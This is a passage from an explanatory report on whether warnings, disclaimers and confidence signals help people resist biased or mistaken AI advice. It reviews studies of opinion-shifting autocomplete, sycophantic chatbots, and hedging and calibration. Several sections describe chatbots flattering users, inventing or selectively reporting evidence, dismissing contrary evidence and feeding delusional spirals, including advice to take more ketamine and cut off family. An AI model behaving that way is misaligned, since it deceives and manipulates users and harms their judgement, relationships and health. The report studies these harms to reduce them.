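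Knowing how much to discount biased advice is difficult even when the adviser is human. As Cain explains in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, a listener would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the incentive, how far professional standards restrain him, and how incentives distort advice in general. Most people imagine that a biased expert is lying on purpose, but much bias is unintentional, so they underestimate how much it can distort advice.

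### Slanted suggestions while people write

Many email and word-processing programs now suggest how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people on what happens when the suggestions favour one side.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, those who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the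 AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had written without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. They told some people about the bias beforehand and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

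The strength of this result depends on the wording of the warning, and accounts differ. Naaman says the team told people the AI would be biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would make the test much weaker. The researchers also measured opinions only in the short term, so the shift may fade.

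About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. That may help explain why the warnings failed, since someone who expects bias but sees nothing unfair has little to discount. An earlier study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), found that writers who already agreed with slanted suggestions didn't notice the slant until the researchers pointed it out. One writer thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad.

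### Why writing the words may matter

The suggestions changed opinions more than the list did, so something about writing with them seems to add to the effect. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the cause, but she offered three candidates:

- **Cognitive dissonance.** People dislike holding an opinion that conflicts with what they have just written, so they adjust the opinion.
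- **Self-perception.** People work out what they think partly from what they do. A woman who has written three paragraphs against fracking may conclude that she opposes it.
- **Biased scanning.** Writing one side's arguments makes them easier to recall when the survey asks for an opinion.

A warning about the AI would do little against any of these. It gives people a reason to distrust the assistant, but by the time they state an opinion, the assistant's arguments are already in their essay and feel like their own.

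However, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. That fits biased scanning best, because a suggestion can bring an argument to mind even if the writer rejects the wording. These people chose not to accept anything, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he doesn't have to discount anything, but the experiments didn't test this habit.

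### Flattery after a warning

An AI can also be biased towards what its user already thinks. This tendency to agree with and flatter users is called sycophancy. It arises partly because companies train chatbots on users' ratings, and users rate agreement highly.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the forum's readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

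In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends, by about half a point. Across the team's experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described these chatbots as "objective" or "fair". People trusted advice less when they believed an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

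In another of the experiments, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so a warning that makes a chatbot seem less objective should reduce its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in their banner experiment, in which the chatbot took everyone's side. Besides the plain AI notice, they tried a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A longer version added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

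Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they hardly changed how people saw the conflict. People's belief that they were in the right was 0.08 standard deviations lower with the shorter warning and 0.09 lower with the longer one, and neither difference was statistically significant. Their willingness to make amends also barely changed.

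In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which used nearly the same set-up, sycophancy made people feel more in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the width of the confidence interval. The warnings therefore removed about an eighth of the effect, and probably no more than a third. The comparison is rough, partly because the other chatbot in that experiment openly disapproved of people's behaviour rather than staying neutral. But it suggests that a sycophancy banner does much less than the specific deepfake warning, which removed about five eighths of the video's effect.

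Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the flattery may work through feelings. People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. People may also accept that chatbots flatter other users while believing their own chatbot has judged them fairly. The banner doesn't contradict this belief, because "may agree with you even when you are wrong" still allows for the user being right this time.

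Even an unambiguous warning may not remove all of the effect. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer. They told some players explicitly and repeatedly that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they played. These players still felt better about themselves than players who got neutral feedback, and they rated both their own performance and the computer more highly.

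### Delusional spiralling

Weeks or months of flattery from a chatbot can lead to delusional spiralling, in which long conversations make a person highly confident in an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling.

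*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in the conversations it studied attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence that users raised against a belief.

Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral. People who became suspicious and stopped, though, would rarely appear in a collection of harmful cases like this one. Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether people like Torres were reasoning badly or whether sycophancy would mislead even someone who reasoned perfectly. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary user who changes her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence justifies, given what she assumes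 about its source.

The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
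3. The chatbot chooses its reply. Some of the time it replies sycophantically, making whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated and inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The share of sycophantic replies is the sycophancy rate.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

If a few of the chatbot's early replies happen to push a user towards a falsehood, she states it more often, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it. This can happen even though the chatbot isn't designed to promote any particular belief.

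Chandra and colleagues compared two kinds of user. A naive user assumes the chatbot is always impartial. An informed user knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but not how common they are. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and learns the real rate from the conversation. For each rate tested, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

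Very few naive users became certain of the falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. The share rose with the sycophancy rate and reached half when every reply was sycophantic. Informed users did far better, but at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 they still became certain of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. At rates of 0.6 and above, the flattery was so obvious that they soon stopped trusting the chatbot.

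In this model, reducing a chatbot's sycophancy rate from 0.7 to 0.4 would help naive users but might slightly increase the danger to informed ones, because the remaining flattery would be harder to spot. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate, now out of date, of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that never invents evidence. When it is sycophantic, it reports whichever of its two true pieces of evidence better suits the user's opinion. It misled naive users less often than the inventing chatbot did, but it was more dangerous for informed users, producing more false certainty than an impartial chatbot at every sycophancy rate from 0.2 upwards. The researchers think this is because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. A chatbot that invents evidence can agree with its user every time,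 which soon looks suspicious, while one limited to true evidence sometimes has none that suits the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. It asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example. When it chose valid examples at random, 29.5% of people found the rule. When it chose valid examples that also fitted the person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by two", only 8.4% did. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% did.

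Nobody warned these people, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped. But a notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" would not have described the problem, because the misleading examples all fit the rule. Batista and Griffiths also prompted one version of the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, without telling it which examples to choose. With that version, 11.8% of people found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

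### What one agreement is worth

An example with a single reply shows how an informed user discounts a chatbot's agreement. Suppose she thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and tells the chatbot that she believes it. Half the time, the chatbot agrees regardless of the evidence. The other half, it honestly reports evidence that points the right way 60% of the time.

If the chatbot agrees, a naive user treats the reply as honest evidence and raises her belief to 0.60. An informed user works out how likely the chatbot was to agree in either case:

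- If the claim is true, the chance is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$.
- If the claim is false, the chance is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$.

Agreement is only slightly more likely when the claim is true, so her belief rises only slightly:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.53$$

If the chatbot disagrees, both users lower their belief to 0.40. Only an honest reply can disagree, so disagreement deserves full weight even from a flattering chatbot. For the informed user, one disagreement cancels about three agreements. She would need 35 agreements in a row to become 99% sure, while the naive user would need 12.

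This informed user has an advantage over the simulated one because she knows the chatbot flatters half the time. A real user who reads that a chatbot "may agree with you" doesn't know whether to stop at 0.53, stop at 0.59, or not move at all.

### How much harm an informed user can suffer

Probability theory limits how often an informed user can become certain of a falsehood. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, then of all the conversations in which she becomes 99% sure of a claim, the claim is true in at least 99%. Otherwise 99% would have been the wrong level of confidence. So for every 99 conversations that leave her certain and right, at most one leaves her certain and wrong. Because she started at even odds, true and false claims are equally common, and the same ratio applies to the two probabilities:

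$$P(\text{certain} \mid \text{false}) \le \frac{1}{99}\,P(\text{certain} \mid \text{true}) \le \frac{1}{99}$$

So when a claim is false, she becomes 99% sure of it at most about 1% of the time, no matter how long the conversation lasts or whether the chatbot invents or selects its evidence.

The limit is an average over all the sycophancy rates the user considered possible, which in the simulation range from 0 to 1, weighted by how likely she thought each one. The danger could be higher than 1 in 99 at a particular rate, such as 0.3, if it was lower at others, but it couldn't be as high as 5% across more than about a fifth of the range. The limit also rises with the user's initial belief. Someone who starts out 80% sure of a false claim can become 99% sure of it up to 4 times in 99.

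The words "Even in Ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title are accurate but easy to misread. The users who spiralled up to half the time were ideal only in how they updated their beliefs, because they started out wrongly believing that the chatbot was impartial. A warning corrects that belief, and in the model it removes most of the danger. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* summarises the finding as "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion", which is true but omits how rarely this happens to someone who knows about the sycophancy.

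Chandra and colleagues write that, in some cases, the two remedies can reduce the danger to slightly more than that of an impartial chatbot. They add that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, which is a fair reason not to rely on a warning alone.

The model predicts that warnings help much more than they did in the experiments. This is probably because the model's informed user keeps an exact estimate of how often the chatbot flatters her and discounts every reply accordingly, which people can't do. Participants in the banner experiment had only a sentence at the top of the screen, and they were judging their own behaviour, which is much harder to do impartially than weighing evidence about vaccines.

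### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In the economists' example, a prosecutor can influence a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor can't lie about the results of an investigation, but he can choose what kind to carry out. He chooses one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions out of 100, although everyone knows that only 30 defendants are guilty.

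The judge reasons correctly, but half of her convictions are wrong because she is willing to convict when the probability of guilt is only 50%. If she required 99%, at most one conviction in a hundred would be wrong.

How much a known bias can hurt someone who takes advice from an AI depends on how sure she needs to be before she acts. The reasoning that gives 1 in 99 for a user who waits until she is 99% sure gives 1 in 4 for one who acts at 80%. Few people wait for 99% certainty before sending an angry message to a friend. Chandra and colleagues chose a high threshold because they were studying delusions, so we can learn little from their results about the smaller mistakes that flattery encourages every day.

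### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A warning can also change what the adviser does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), the study on which Cain's dissertation builds, 147 students guessed the value of coins in six jars. Some acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The others saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read the suggestion and made an estimate. They earned more for more accurate estimates. The researchers also paid some advisers more when these estimates were accurate, but paid other advisers more when the estimates were high.

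The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The dissertation gives the average advice:

| What the adviser earned more for | Did the listener know? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4, so a listener who knew about the conflict had to subtract an extra $4 to cancel the effect of the disclosure. According to Cain and colleagues, listeners generally discounted biased advice too little.

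The researchers suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected listeners to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate. Others may have felt freer to mislead people who had been told of the conflict, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both explanations.

The dissertation also describes an experiment in which Cain and Moore warned people about the direction of a bias. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. Other students got a vague warning or heard that the number was random. The suggestions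 strongly influenced the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. But with so few students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a partial benefit. Cain and Moore also didn't tell the students how large the bias was.

### When disclosure made advisers more honest

Later experiments with paid advisers had mixed results. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when listeners learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice.

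Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so any suggestion outside it had to be a deliberate lie. A patient whose doctor recommends an expensive drug can't tell a lie from an honest misjudgement. Cain has his own earlier findings to defend, but the objection is good, and Church and Kuang acknowledge the same limitation. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

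Advice from a chatbot is usually closer to the doctor's case. A man whose chatbot tells him he owes his brother no apology may never find out whether that was bad advice. Competition may not help much either, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that flatter them.

A banner telling users that a chatbot may flatter them may also ease its developers' consciences, so that they feel less pressure to fix the flattery. No experiment has tested this. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that a warning that lowers trust without reducing influence may give users and regulators a false sense of protection.

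### What to put in a warning about bias

A warning about bias should give the bias's direction and, if possible, its size. "In tests, this assistant sided with half of the people whom other readers thought were in the wrong" gives both, unlike "This assistant may be biased", and makes it harder for users to assume that the problem affects only other people. The figure must come from tests of the model in use, because sycophancy varies a lot between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites a benchmark in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and both models are now old. An outdated figure could lead people to discount good advice.

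Even when people are given a figure for the bias, most won't calculate a discount, so it is better to give them something to do. One option is to ask the question again from the other person's side. Someone who wants to know whether she was right to miss her sister's wedding can start a new conversation and describe the same events as her sister would. If the chatbot sides with both of them, its agreement is no evidence that she was right. An easier option is to ask a neutral question, such as "What are the arguments for and against this plan?", without revealing which answer she hopes for. The AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

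A product can do some of this automatically. A writing assistant could ask for the writer's own view before offering suggestions, or offer one suggestion from each side. A chatbot could present the absent person's point of view before judging a quarrel, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. These changes also work for people who never read the warning, as does training a model to flatter less.

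## Saying how likely an answer is to be wrong

A biased adviser errs in one direction, so people who know the direction can at least try to adjust. Most of an AI's mistakes have no direction, so people need to know which answers to check. Developers can express doubt in several ways, listed here from the vaguest to the most specific:

- **A standing disclaimer**, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is the same for every answer.
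- **Hedging words** inside an answer, such as "I'm not sure, but".
- **A number or colour for the whole answer**, such as "85% confident" or the colour-coded ratings that researchers have tried with physicians.
- **Marks on single words or claims**, such as red shading on a doubtful date.

Everything except the disclaimer can vary with the answer, which helps only if the AI has some idea of when it is wrong.

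### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of the answers marked "80% confident", 80% should be right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a primary target, because people can't trust a capable model without knowing when it is reliable.

Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

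$$\text{error}=\sum_{\text{groups}}\frac{\text{answers in group}}{\text{all answers}}\times\left|\text{average confidence}-\text{share right}\right|$$

Suppose a chatbot states 90% confidence in 60 answers and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It states 60% confidence in another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0=0.09$, or nine percentage points.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without helping people choose which answers to check. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time could put "80% confident" under every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but every answer would carry the same warning. To be useful for choosing, the signal must also discriminate, which means being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly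 chosen wrong one. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that published AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that gets 25% of answers wrong would have to discard more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. A product that marked doubtful answers instead of withholding them would have to mark more than half of its right answers as doubtful to reach the same error rate among its unmarked answers.

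Improving a model's calibration may not improve its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied GPT-4.1, an older model, as it chose puzzle pieces that a human partner had described. The probabilities it gave its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. When the researchers asked it separately how confident it was, the average fell to 55% and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15. But the AUC, which measures discrimination, rose only from 0.64 to 0.65.

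A bad confidence score can be worse than none. Anyone who believed those 97% figures would have seen little reason to check the answers. Even modest scores can mislead if they are unrelated to accuracy, because people may follow them instead of their own judgment. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a reader has time to check 20. She might find eight errors by checking the answers that look odd to her. If she instead checks the 20 with the lowest scores, and the scores are unrelated to accuracy, she will find about four.

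### A disclaimer under every answer

In Kıyak and colleagues' study, the standard notice made no detectable difference to medical students. An experiment with a different disclaimer had a more hopeful result, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 Americans to solve two logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and to estimate by eye the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately made much of the advice bad.

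One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table gives the results for the law test, counting only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

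| Form of the advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

People who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. Bo and colleagues summarise this by dividing the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04) and was the only intervention to improve it significantly.

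In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe this experiment as the most direct evidence so far that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior". That is hard to reconcile with the law test, where the disclaimer did improve behaviour. But their reading is close to the conclusion in the paper's own abstract, that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. On the jars, none of them significantly improved the ratio. The disclaimer did make people less likely to adopt the AI's number almost unchanged. The share who did so fell from 32% to 21% when the AI's number was no better than their own, but it also fell from 47% to 39% when the AI's number was better, although the second drop could be due to chance.

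The result for the law test is also fragile. With three interventions and two tasks, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve people's final scores. The tables therefore support a conclusion between the two readings, that a disclaimer may have helped with one kind of problem. Someone should repeat the test.

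If the benefit is real, several details could explain why this disclaimer did better than the standard one. It asked people to do something, and it came with each piece of advice. People had also worked out their own answer first, so they had an alternative when they doubted the AI's. They saw the disclaimer at most four times, too few to stop noticing it. Bo and colleagues accept that the effect may not last.

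### Hedging in ordinary words

People respond strongly to how an AI words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
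| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on one of the phrases "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" much more than the other, though a developer could easily treat them as synonyms. All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgments, and small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance.

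Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but"), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, which mention uncertainty without saying whose it is, had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Perhaps people take an impersonal hedge as a remark about medicine in general rather than about the AI's answer. Kim and colleagues reported a gain in accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as showing none.

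Most answers contain no hedge, so people have to guess how confident the AI is from the way it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. Across its experiments, 301 Americans each read an AI's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The internal probabilities of the models, all now long out of date, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the internal probabilities contained useful information about errors that readers were not getting.

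Longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer without making them any better at telling whether it was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions too, partly because the researchers had chosen unusually many questions on which the models were unsure. Anyone who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have trusted them too much.

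Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of their real confidence. When the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it only simulates using an AI whose wording always matches its confidence. People who used such an AI might learn to pay more attention to its wording.

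Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people had only the AI's text and their own knowledge, and most had no expertise in the subjects. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can show people that they need a better answer, but they also need a way to find one. Kim and colleagues' participants had links to follow, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy.

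### A confidence rating for the whole answer

A confidence percentage looks more precise than a hedge, but people disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight people who used AI regularly. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during their interview. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Even a well-calibrated 85% could lead her to skip a check she would otherwise have made.

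The team then ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at five times the correct dose. Most screenshots had a high or low confidence rating, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The others had only a list of sources or no indicator.

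On a scale from 1 to 5, people scored the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average when the answers carried a high confidence rating and 3.62 when they carried a low one. The difference was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but whether the answer was right made no more difference. A low rating reduced trust in right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The researchers had attached high and low ratings to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment measured how strongly people react to a rating and left open how much an accurate one would help.

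Differences between the types of indicator disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is a minor criticism, since the indicators are meant to help people before they find out. A more important result for developers is that trust then fell by 0.57 points on average after a high rating and by 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues suggest erring towards caution, because a confident mistake breaks an expectation that the rating created.

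In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, looking for more information online was among the most common ways of checking a chatbot's answer, while asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common. So a confidence rating may be most useful if it prompts people to search online, as they already do when they have doubts.

### Marks on words and reasoning steps

Marks inside an answer should help people find the doubtful part. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, nearly all of them graduates, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI. The AI was wrong on four of the eight. People could follow its links or search the web before answering yes or no. There were four versions, with 48 people using each:

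- no information about uncertainty;
- a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer;
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word.

Word marks made people agree with the AI on 73% of questions instead of 67%. Agreement rose by about the same amount when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) as when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the rest look reliable, just as labelling some fake videos can make unlabelled videos seem real.

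People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no scores, but they checked less. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the scores as a substitute for outside checking. But the diagram also laid out the arguments for and against the answer, and those may have satisfied people instead of the scores. Testing a diagram with no scores would have separated the two explanations.

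None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The researchers had deliberately left the AI's scores uncorrected, as many products would, and such scores tend to be overconfident. The questions were also very hard to check. One participant searched carefully and felt very confident in the results, but got only half the answers right.

The two experiments with marked words had opposite results. In the one by Bo and colleagues, highlighting made people follow less of the advice, both right and wrong. In Villavicencio's, agreement with the AI rose. Bo's participants had already committed to an answer, so any doubt about the advice was a reason to keep their own. Villavicencio's participants saw the AI's answer before giving theirs, and they could also reduce the shading by raising the threshold for it. These differences might explain the conflict, but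 the rise in agreement only just reached statistical significance, so it could also be due to chance.

A more basic problem with shading uncertain words is that readers naturally take the shading as doubt about the claim, when it shows only uncertainty about which word to use. A model may be uncertain whether to write "doctor" or "physician" but confident of the fact, or it may assign a high probability to a false date.

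### Why hedges also make people reject right answers

In several of these experiments, signs of doubt made people warier of both right and wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study shows how this happens. In the study, 210 people in Britain read recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces on a board that its human partner couldn't see. The participants decided whether they would accept each move, and only about 36% of the moves were right.

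| What people read | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |

People who saw the usual message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Hedges helped a lot when they appeared only on wrong moves, but the researchers needed an answer key to place them, and no real product has one.

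When the AI's own uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. People had no way of knowing which hedges were warranted. They accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. People responded sensibly to the hedges, but the hedges were poorly placed.

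Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. This is plausible but unproven, because with about 42 people in each group, the differences in acceptance between these hedges and a description alone were not statistically significant. If the average differences are real, the hedges would lead people to reject about seven more right moves in every 100 and catch about four more wrong ones. That is a good trade if accepting a wrong move does at least twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. But the same hedge can become harmful as a model improves. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would reject about 17 more right answers in every 100 and catch less than one more error.

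### Choosing the wording, the place and the level of detail

Before displaying a confidence signal, a developer should test how well it separates right answers from wrong ones on the questions users actually ask. If it marks right answers as doubtful almost as often as wrong ones, it is better to leave it out. A plain reminder to check, placed under answers where mistakes would be serious, is more honest, though the only evidence that it works is one result on one task.

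When the signal is good enough, the experiments support using a first-person hedge rather than an impersonal one. Developers should choose a few phrases, test how much people rely on an answer after each, and use them consistently. If they give a number, they should explain what it counts, as in "About 7 in 10 answers with this rating turn out to be right. Nobody has checked this one." Without the second sentence, some people would assume that the AI had checked the answer.

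The hedge should come next to the claim it concerns. Marking whole claims as uncertain is probably better than marking single words, because readers can look up a claim, but none of these experiments compared the two directly. More detail doesn't always help, and the diagram reduced outside checking. The extra detail in the puzzle study worked because it described the piece the AI had chosen, which people could compare with what they had asked for. That description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones, even though it included no estimate of confidence.

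Giving people a next step also helps. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the passages most in need of checking, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 people checked long answers more efficiently and with less effort using the tool than using ordinary confidence marks. They had been asked to check the answers, so the study can't show whether the tool would lead anyone to check without being asked. A chatbot could apply the same idea in a single sentence: "I'm not sure about the 500 mg starting dose, so compare it with the leaflet in the box before you take any."

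## Preparing professionals to catch AI errors

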